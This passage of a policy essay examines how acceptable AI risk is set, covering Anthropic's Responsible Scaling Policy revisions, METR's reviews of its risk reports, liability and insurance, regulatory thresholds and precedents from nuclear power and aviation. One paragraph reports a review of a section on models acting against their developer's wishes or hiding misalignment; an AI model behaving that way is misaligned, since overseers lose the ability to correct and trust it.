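After eight releases, the chance is 5% a year, even though nobody has broken the rule. A 2% cap on the total would have blocked the third release.

The same reasoning can also justify removing safeguards. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 1% if both developers protect their models, 4% if only one does, and 4.5% if neither does. The last increase is small because most attackers need only one unprotected model. Once one developer has dropped its safeguards, the other can drop its own and add only half a percentage point. The first can then make the same argument, because restoring its safeguards alone would lower the risk only from 4.5% to 4%. Each developer answers for half a point, although together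 they have added 3.5 points. Marginal risk measures the effect of one developer's decision, so it can't show whether the total risk is acceptable.

The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August 2026 report discusses both absolute and marginal risk.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

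After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". But the limits were becoming harder to apply. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

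Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. The company committed instead to publishing a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals and regular Risk Reports on its models. TIME reported at the time that Anthropic also kept a much narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

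Anthropic mainly argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and a careful company that stopped would lose its influence over how the technology developed. Semafor reported that one executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. It had hoped in 2023 that the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this hadn't happened. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

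In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from any AI lab are worthless. Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but that does not fully answer the critics' doubts about whether its promises can be relied on. A promise to pause matters only when a company would rather continue, which is most likely when rivals are close behind. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, so people who relied on the promise could reasonably have assumed that it accounted for competition.

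California's SB 53, already in force, permits a change like this if the developer justifies it publicly. Anthropic had written a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with that law.

In April Anthropic clarified in its policy that it remained free, but not obliged, to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July and keeps an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

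### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic has a threshold for the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research, because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find and fix problems in each one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the two conditions for meeting it. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of capability improvement twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research, rather than from other causes such as more computing power.

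Cotra argues that doubling the overall pace of progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work inside the company. Progress comes from computing power as well as better methods, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Cotra's rough estimate for Anthropic is ten times, because good ideas become harder to find as research speeds up.

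In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97.

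METR had also reviewed Anthropic's previous report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence for this inadequate.

It published several assessments of the August report and the research behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the danger that a model might act against its developer's wishes. Anthropic argued in that section of its *Risk Report* (2026) that the expected harm from known misalignment was "low" and that severe, pervasive misalignment it hadn't detected was "very unlikely". The three reviewers worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

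On November 5, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

The evidence behind that view was hard for anyone else to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company shared internal data with the evaluators and let them interview its staff. It then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying this could help other developers go faster. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that most of the team thought capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3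 wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged this problem but defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

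Estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could settle whether Anthropic was above or below a limit of 2. The policy left that judgment to Anthropic. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic came to a similar conclusion within days, though on different grounds. While preparing to sell shares to the public, it had said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it filed another amendment saying that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on "what we have observed from current models". The day before that filing, Anthropic had written that its new model, Claude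 Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

The policy no longer required a pause, but Anthropic soon chose a limited one. On November 30, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Halting general release doesn't by itself stop a company from training more capable models or using them internally, and Anthropic can end a voluntary pause when it likes.

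Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' choices can change the risk. This is a good argument for better safeguards, but it leaves open how much risk Anthropic would accept once they are in place. The company's next policy document may come closer to an answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it will address both how fast AI development should go and which models are too dangerous to deploy.

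## The theoretical case for and against limits set by regulators

Even if a developer published an exact figure for the risk it would accept, the figure would reflect the developer's own potential gains and losses. Harm to everyone else is an externality. In the law article *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt compares it with carbon emissions because in both cases the companies that cause the harm have too little reason to prevent it.

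### The externality argument in numbers

Suppose a company worth $500 billion is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would earn the company $10 billion and benefit everyone else by $5 billion, so society would gain $15 billion. But the model might cause a disaster costing $20 trillion, roughly two-thirds of what the United States produces in a year.

The company can lose no more than the $500 billion it is worth, so with a $10 billion gain it breaks even at a 2% chance of disaster. Society would lose $20 trillion and gain $15 billion, so it breaks even at a 0.075% chance. The company would therefore accept a risk about 27 times as high as society should.

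| Chance of disaster | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | Gain of $9.75 billion | Gain of $5 billion |
| 1% | Gain of $5 billion | Loss of $185 billion |
| 2% | Breaks even | Loss of $385 billion |

The same gap affects spending on safety. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1% and a $5 billion safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would reduce society's expected loss by $100 billion but the company's by only $2.5 billion, so the company would not buy it.

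The example assumes that the company knows the odds, cares only about its average financial result and would lose everything in a disaster. Managers who feared hurting people would be more careful than the example assumes, while those who overrated their own skill or expected the government to rescue the company would be less careful.

The size of the wider benefits matters even more. If the release were worth $400 billion to society, society would also break even at 2%, and if it were worth more, the company would be too cautious. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases could accept this arithmetic and still oppose a strict limit on releases. But the $5 billion safeguard would still be worth its price to society and not to the company, so larger benefits weaken the case for blocking a release more than the case for requiring precautions.

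### Liability, insurance and reputation

Legal liability is the main alternative to a limit set in advance. If victims could recover all their losses from the company responsible, it would have to treat those losses as its own, and no official would need to choose a numerical limit. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, points out that lawsuits can also compensate injured people, which risk regulation often fails to do, and that lawmakers can learn from their outcomes where the rules need to change.

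In the example, the company loses everything only because it is liable for the damage. Without liability, it might lose $100 billion in sales and investor confidence after a disaster, and would accept a 10% chance of one. Liability lowers the chance it would accept to 2%, but no further, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest of the damages. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

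Many victims would also struggle to win in court. Kolt gives the example of an AI tool that writes insecure software. The software's users may suffer most, but they have never dealt with the tool's developer. They would have to trace the flaw back through the engineers who used the tool, and those engineers may be liable themselves for not checking its code. If each user has lost only a little, few will find it worth suing.

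Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. Suppose the law required cover for the first $2 trillion of damage, and an insurer charged a premium equal to the loss it expected. At a 1% chance of disaster, the premium would be $20 billion, twice what the release would earn. The company would then break even at a 0.4% chance of disaster. It wouldn't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would be paying to insure losses it could otherwise leave to the victims.

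Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, favours a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes. A specialist insurer or a mutual owned by its policyholders would provide the cover, and developers could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Besides charging premiums, insurers can inspect a company, refuse to cover it or fund safety research. But Trout describes critics' evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win business and encouraged customers to comply only superficially. Kolt adds that some losses may be too large for any single company or insurer to cover.

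An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), recommends copying the nuclear industry's liability rules. Developers would be liable for defined catastrophes even if they had not been careless, and nobody else could be sued, but developers' liability would be capped. The cap favors developers less than it seems to, because bankruptcy already limits what they can pay, and a known maximum makes the risk easier to insure.

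Reputation protects customers better than it protects bystanders. A bank that distrusts a model can choose another, but a family that loses electricity after an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customer. One company's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, every company would benefit from preventing it, but each would prefer that the others pay for prevention.

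*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that liability after the event is useless for the very worst outcomes, because nobody would be left alive to pay. The paper instead proposes penalising a developer that deploys a dangerous system without independent safety certification, whether or not harm follows. For the largest risks, liability therefore works only if someone other than the developer decides in advance what a system must do to be certified, which is what regulators do.

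### How competition punishes caution

The externality argument would apply even to a company with no rivals, and competition makes the problem worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race between two developers to deploy artificial general intelligence, an AI system with broadly human-level abilities. In the model, a catastrophe harms both developers, whichever one causes it.

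Suppose each developer's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost each of them $500 billion. A developer that deploys first faces an expected loss of $50 billion. If it holds back and its rival deploys an equally dangerous system, it faces the same expected loss and misses the larger share of the profits. The cost of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the decision, however large it is. A $100 billion penalty for unsafe deployment would affect it, because only the developer that deployed would pay. The penalty would add $10 billion to the expected cost of deploying first, so each developer would wait until deployment was worth more or the system was safer.

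Kolt also describes a competitive race to the bottom in which developers that invest in safety fall behind and the most reckless come to dominate. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, to avoid losing ground to OpenAI. They allow that Google may have been too cautious before, but object that it changed its tolerance for commercial reasons, without considering what the public interest required.

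A limit that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of caution, but a national regulator can't bind every developer. If the United States restrained its own companies while Chinese companies continued, it would be at the same disadvantage as a cautious firm with less cautious competitors. The competition argument is therefore stronger for an international limit than for a national one. A country with a large market can still influence foreign companies, because they have to follow its rules to sell there, and Kolt notes that multinationals sometimes apply European rules worldwide to avoid making separate products.

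How much society gains from intervening also depends on how large the risk is and how much time companies save by ignoring it. In the model in *Both eyes open* (2023), companies are most likely to skip precautions against society's wishes when the risk is high and skipping them saves relatively little time. The case for regulation is weaker if the risk is small and precautions would delay large benefits by years.

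### People who never agreed to the risk

Even if the company could pay for any disaster and had no rivals, the people exposed could still object that nobody had asked them. Unlike a patient who agrees to a risky operation after hearing the odds, someone whose electricity fails because a stranger misused a model never agreed to the risk.

*The Right to AI* (2025) bases its case for public participation partly on the democratic principle that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI technologists for trying to set risk tolerances themselves, without democratic deliberation. This objection would apply even if a developer set the right limit.

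A further, practical reason to give the decision to a government is that society accepts risk from all AI companies together, as Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Tiers*, a memo based on a meeting of experts convened by an Oxford research group. If ten developers each stayed below a 1% yearly chance of a separate disaster, the chance of at least one disaster could still be almost 10%. No single developer can limit that total. Caputo and colleagues conclude that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable, though they recognise that companies have much of the technical expertise needed to manage it. Campos and colleagues also say that regulators should choose the risk tolerance, through democratically legitimate processes.

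Regulators don't have a perfect claim to decide either. Most are appointed rather than elected, and an AI disaster could hurt people in countries that had no part in appointing them. A legislature that approved a limit after public consultation would have a better claim than an agency that chose one alone. But the legitimacy argument is only about who should choose the limit, so a democratically chosen limit could still be reckless or needlessly strict.

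### From a risk threshold to a release decision

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds while estimates of risk are still poor. Developers would rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. Ideally, regulators would set the risk thresholds.

Regulators must first define the risk by deciding which harms count, over what period and area, and how directly the model must have contributed. For Larch, they might choose a blackout anywhere in the world, within a one-year period, that affects at least a million people and follows an attack in which the model helped. A narrow category needs a stricter limit than a broad one because it makes up only part of the total risk.

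Regulators then choose the acceptable level. Koessler and colleagues identify three difficult choices: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and whether to err towards caution when the evidence is uncertain. Regulators in other industries have based their limits on risks people already accept, on limits copied from elsewhere or, less often, on a full cost-benefit analysis. Suppose AI regulators settle on a 1% yearly chance of the blackout.

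The next step is a risk model, which traces how an ability could lead to harm. Suppose experts expect ten criminal groups a year to attempt an attack with Larch's help. They estimate each group's chance of success at different levels of model ability and use those estimates to work out how many attempts the safeguards must stop.

| What the model can do | Each group's chance of success | Yearly chance of a blackout without safeguards | Attempts that safeguards must stop |
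| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find known flaws in grid software | 0.1% | 1% | None |
| Find new flaws with an expert's help | 0.5% | 5% | 80% |
| Carry out a whole intrusion alone | 2% | 18% | 95% |

The first capability threshold belongs at the second row, where the risk without safeguards would exceed 1%. Larch's developer can then test whether the model finds new flaws with an expert's help. If it does, the developer must show that its safeguards stop at least four in five attempts. The people deciding on releases don't have to estimate the chance of a blackout from scratch each time.

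Koessler and colleagues would also let developers compare a direct estimate of risk with the risk threshold, in case the capability thresholds are wrong or out of date. If the estimate exceeded the risk threshold, the developer might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to stop the release. Until estimates improve, though, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them.

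This method would make developers' limits easier to compare. At present, a company might unknowingly tolerate ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons because it chose the two capability thresholds separately.

The proposal's weak point is that risk estimates only "inform" capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company might keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the model's abilities bring large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimates. A company under commercial pressure can usually find such reasons. The proposal would therefore constrain developers much more if a regulator could veto the decision than if the company only had to tell its own board.

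### Objections to setting a number

The most serious objection to limits set by regulators is that the risks are poorly measured, which officials also gave as a reason for leaving the limit to developers. For example, the risks in the table would be up to three times as high if thirty groups attacked the grid instead of ten. Koessler and colleagues call the lack of reliable estimates the main limitation of risk thresholds.

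But some decisions don't need a precise estimate. In the $20 trillion example, suppose experts put the chance of disaster at 1% but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The true figure would be between 0.1% and 10%. That whole range is above society's break-even point of 0.075%, so a regulator could refuse the release. If the estimate were 0.1% with the same margin of error, the range would be 0.01% to 1%, which includes the break-even point, so the estimate wouldn't settle the decision. Caputo and colleagues recommend larger safety margins where measurement is worse, and descriptions of scenarios where the uncertainty is too great to use numbers.

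A numerical estimate can also make a guess look like a measurement, and a firm limit gives companies a reason to guess low. Koessler and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, dividing a risk into steps and asking different people to assess each one. For a biological attack, assessors might separately estimate how much the model helps with the idea, obtaining the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. This makes it harder for one person to aim for a convenient total, but it doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If all five assessors set their figures 30% too low and the developer multiplied them, the result would be about a sixth of what it should be. Outside assessors, or a regulator's own estimate, would be a better check.

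Kaminski also warns that numbers can hide decisions about values. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls it a "science charade" when experts present a policy choice as a technical finding. Kaminski's example is regulators who had to judge from animal studies how much of a cancer-causing substance people could safely eat. They used a factor of one hundred to convert the results to humans, which looked scientific but was largely a decision about how cautious to be.

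The same could happen with Larch. With a cut-off of a million people, a blackout affecting 900,000 doesn't count, and counting only people gives no extra weight to a hospital. An engineer could make both choices in an appendix that no politician reads. Kaminski adds that harms that are hard to count, such as a loss of dignity or privacy, may drop out of the analysis. This is a good reason to publish the value choices separately and have elected officials approve them. Leaving the number to developers wouldn't solve the problem, because their experts make the same choices with less outside scrutiny.

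Critics also doubt that regulators know enough about AI to set limits. Choosing a limit requires different knowledge from checking whether a company has met it. To decide what chance of a blackout is acceptable, officials need to know how a blackout affects hospitals, businesses and homes, but they need to know very little about how a model works. Checking a developer's claim that the chance is below 1% is much harder. Koessler and colleagues say this would take "a lot of effort and expertise" and might require regulators to produce their own estimates. Regulators could require the developer to set out its evidence and reasoning, but they would still need staff able to find any mistakes in it.

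Those staff might come from the industry or hope to work there later, and they would depend on it for information. Caputo and colleagues warn that companies could capture auditors as well as government agencies, so that the overseers come to serve the companies they oversee. Kaminski sees a similar danger in rules that regulators keep adjusting in consultation with companies.

A captured regulator could be worse than none, because its approval might reassure the public and protect the company in court. Kaminski cites a 2008 case in which the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device blocked injury claims under state law. A law creating an AI regulator could reduce this danger by preserving victims' right to sue.

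Fixed limits can also become outdated. This is a stronger objection to rules that cap computing power or require particular safeguards than to limits on harm. A 1% chance of a major blackout means the same thing whatever kind of model causes it, and a developer can meet the limit with a safeguard invented after the regulator set it. The acceptable level may still need to change as the benefits of AI grow or people become better at coping with blackouts, so a regulator would need to review it regularly.

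Finally, a limit may deprive society of the benefits of models it keeps from the public. If a regulator in the $20 trillion example allowed no more than a 0.01% chance of disaster, it would block a release with a 0.05% chance and cost society an expected $5 billion. That is far less than the $185 billion expected loss from allowing a release with a 1% chance, but the comparison would be very different if the model were likely to bring major medical advances.

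Such benefits are hard to include in the calculation. Koessler and colleagues note that maritime regulators have used company revenue to estimate the benefits of an industry, but revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis works poorly when uncertainty is high or when nobody can quantify the harms. They mention an alternative from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures and several measures of success. A regulator could use it to look for a release plan that does tolerably well whether AI turns out to be very useful or very dangerous.

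### Reasonable care instead of a number

A law can also limit risk by requiring reasonable care. Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain that common-law courts weigh the danger against both the cost of a precaution and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. A speed limit of five kilometres an hour would prevent many deaths but make cars almost useless. Courts rarely put exact figures on these factors and instead look for an obvious mismatch between the danger and the effort made to reduce it.

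Fraser and Bello y Villarino objected to the words "as far as possible" in the draft AI Act. They argued that a company can always take one more precaution, so it can't know when to stop. The European Commission had earlier insisted on the same standard for medical devices, with no allowance for cost. The industry group for the bodies that certify devices then reported that it was unclear when a product was safe enough to sell. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document.

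Companies could instead cite the "state of the art", which in practice often meant whatever was normal in their industry. If the same test applied to AI, the largest developers could influence the legal standard through their own practices, including any decision to accept more risk to keep up with a rival.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, which lets a company omit a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times as large. The $5 billion safeguard in the earlier example would prevent $100 billion in expected harm, so the company would have to buy it, even at a price of $300 billion. Companies could no longer claim to ignore cost while privately taking it into account. A company might also have to withhold a system if, after every sensible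 precaution, it was still too dangerous for its benefits to justify.

This approach is more flexible than a numerical limit, but its results are harder to predict, and somebody still has to weigh the factors before any harm happens. If the company does the weighing, it has a financial interest in resolving doubts in its own favour. Technical standards bodies are a poor substitute because they are usually dominated by technology insiders who have little experience with human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore want regulators to issue detailed guidance and people affected by the systems to help shape it.

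### When a ban works better

Risk thresholds and reasonable care both allow an activity once it is safe enough, which is the wrong test for some harms. Kaminski argues that risk regulation tends to try to fix a technology so that people can use it, instead of asking whether they should use it at all.

One such case is a practice that violates a right. Suppose a city uses AI to score residents' political loyalty and moves the least loyal 1% to the back of the queue for housing. If the system made housing cheaper to run for everyone else, it might pass a cost-benefit analysis. But people have a right not to be punished for their political views, and savings for their neighbours don't cancel it. Kaminski notes that risk analysis deals in totals, so large benefits to society can outweigh even immense harm to individuals. Capability thresholds wouldn't help either, since a very simple model could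 produce the scores. A ban protects the right directly, though legislators may still need exceptions where one right conflicts with another.

A ban can also be better when nobody could undo the harm. A regulator that sets a pollution limit too high can see the damage and tighten the limit, but it can't correct a mistake that has destroyed the society it was protecting. Even a small risk accumulates, and a 1% chance of disaster each year adds up to about 40% over fifty years. The argument for a ban is strongest when the damage would be so widespread that society couldn't recover and learn from it. Permanence alone doesn't justify a ban, since every road death is permanent and countries still allow driving.

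Caputo and colleagues apply similar caution to extremely capable models whose safeguards attackers can remove. If the danger without safeguards is more than society will accept, they say, nobody should deploy the model until its safeguards can withstand attack. The opposing argument is that delay can also do permanent harm, because patients may die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped discover. Supporters of a ban should therefore be able to describe a plausible route to disaster.

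The remaining reason for a ban is that nobody can measure the risk. A 1% limit is useless if competent experts' estimates range from one in a million to one in two. Under the precautionary principle, which Kaminski traces to German environmental law, regulators may act against a serious danger before scientists have settled how likely it is. The United States does this with new medicines and nuclear reactors, which are forbidden until a regulator approves them. Such a ban gives the developer a reason to produce the missing evidence, and the regulator can lift the ban when the evidence arrives. The possible harm has to be severe, however, because almost no new technology would be legal if every unknown danger justified a ban.

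Any ban also needs a precise description of what it forbids. Otherwise, the city could rename its loyalty score a "community reliability index", add a few harmless questions and argue that the law no longer applied. Kaminski also warns of "cliff effects" in laws that sort AI systems into tiers, because two very similar systems can fall into different tiers and face very different rules.

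## The record of nuclear power, aviation, workplaces and food

Public bodies have put figures on acceptable risk in several older industries, and the United States has also tried an outright ban. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and require companies to prove they meet it, but that these limits often came only after a disaster. Officials based most of the figures on risks that people already ran.

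### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Until then, officials had mostly left the subject to experts. A working group chaired by HSE's director general wrote *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which HSE published in 1988. HSE invited and published comments from the public, then revised the document in 1992 after the inquiry into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

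HSE sorts risks into three bands. Risks in the top band are unacceptable whatever their benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the middle band are tolerable if the company has reduced them as far as reasonably practicable. Risks in the bottom band are broadly acceptable, and inspectors don't usually ask for more precautions. HSE deliberately distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit and expect somebody to keep working on it, whereas they take an acceptable risk more or less as it is.

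| Boundary or benchmark | Risk of death per person per year | Grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most a worker should face | 1 in 1,000 | About the most that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted |
| Most a member of the public should face from a large industrial plant | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times stricter than for workers, and close to the risk of dying in traffic |
| Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | 1 in 100,000 | Proposed by the Hinkley Point inquiry; achievable and measurable |
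| Broadly acceptable below this level | 1 in 1 million | About the risk of electrocution at home |

A limit based on the risks people already put up with is easy to explain, but a miner who needed the wages may not have meaningfully accepted the risk. HSE wrote that the people who bear a risk should judge whether it is tolerable, and it left Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power.

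A limit on each person's risk barely addresses accidents that kill many people at once. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, therefore adds that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure came from a study of the oil and chemical installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Ministers had judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements. If Larch's hypothetical blackout killed 50 people, a 1% yearly chance of it would be fifty times the British limit. The comparison is loose, because HSE warns that the figure may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam.

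In practice these upper limits rarely affect decisions. Construction workers' risk of death in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000, far below the 1 in 1,000 limit. HSE calls its figures guidelines, and public concern can outweigh them. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres even though deaths had been rare.

### The "reasonably practicable" test

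Most decisions depend on the test for the middle band, the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, which Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggest for AI. The rule comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a death in a coal mine. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that an employer who leaves out a precaution must show that the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

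Inspectors usually compare the employer's precautions with good practice, and nobody calculates risk against cost. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised after discussions with employers, unions and others. An employer can use a different method if it works at least as well. One company's unusually strict standard doesn't automatically bind its competitors. A new technology may have no recognised good practice, in which case the employer has to compare risk and cost from first principles. A regulator applying this test to advanced AI would probably have to start with that comparison.

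UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, includes a worked example of a chemical plant that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year and will operate for 25 years.

| Harm from one explosion | Value of preventing each case | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 deaths | £1.25 million | £25 million |
| 40 major injuries | £140,000 | £5.6 million |
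| 200 minor injuries | £11,000 | £2.2 million |

The explosion would cause £32.8 million of harm and has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening over the plant's lifetime, so eliminating the risk is worth £8,200. Because so many people could die, the checklist multiplies this by a "disproportion factor" of 10, so the most the company must spend is about £82,000. It would have to buy a £50,000 device that eliminated the risk, even though the price is about six times the expected benefit, but could refuse one costing £500,000.

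The checklist warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely, the ceiling would be £246,000, so a company that rejected a £150,000 device would need to show that its estimate was cautious. A company can't use the calculation to justify an intolerable risk or a failure to follow good practice.

The disproportion factor is a policy choice, and HSE has no formula for it. Its nuclear inspectors' rule of thumb was a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

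The British government now believes that nuclear regulators have become too cautious. A taskforce it commissioned, which reported in November 2025, said that "the Government, not individual regulators" must define tolerable risk (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International). Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, points out that the taskforce's proposals on the gross disproportion test could affect safety law well beyond the nuclear industry. In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation.

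They also objected to the regulator's target for the public's radiation dose from nuclear sites, 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person receives 2.6 from all sources. In July, the Office for Nuclear Regulation proposed raising the figure to 0.1 and calling it a "regulatory focus level". ONR (2026) states that inspectors should not seek further improvements once a site meets this level, and that the level is not a target for companies. If the government's criticism is right, inspectors had been using the old target as a reason to demand more, when they should have treated it as the point at which to stop.

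### American reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tied its risk figures to everyday dangers. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain how it traded safety against cost. The NRC consulted the public, tested a draft and adopted its safety goals in 1986. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other viable ways of generating electricity.

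The NRC then put numbers on "significant". For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. At the death rates of the time, these limits were roughly 1 in 2 million a year for accidents and 1 in 500,000 a year for cancer. The commissioners set the 0.1% figure by judgement rather than calculation, reasoning that at that level people living nearby would have no special cause for concern.

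A risk of 1 in 2 million is too small to observe, so regulators also use limits on accidents at the reactor itself. Behrens and Özcan give the American limits as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. France's limit for core damage is ten times stricter. The NRC mainly uses its goals and these figures to judge whether its rules are strict enough. Operators must meet detailed engineering requirements to keep their licences.

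Engineers estimate the chance of core damage by listing the faults that could start an accident and working out how likely each safety system is to fail in response. These estimates call for some caution because the world's power reactors have had at least five core meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Those reactors differed in design and regulation, so this record doesn't show that any particular American estimate is wrong.

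### Aircraft

Many people say they want AI to be as safe as flying. American and European rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophic failure is one that would normally destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people on board.

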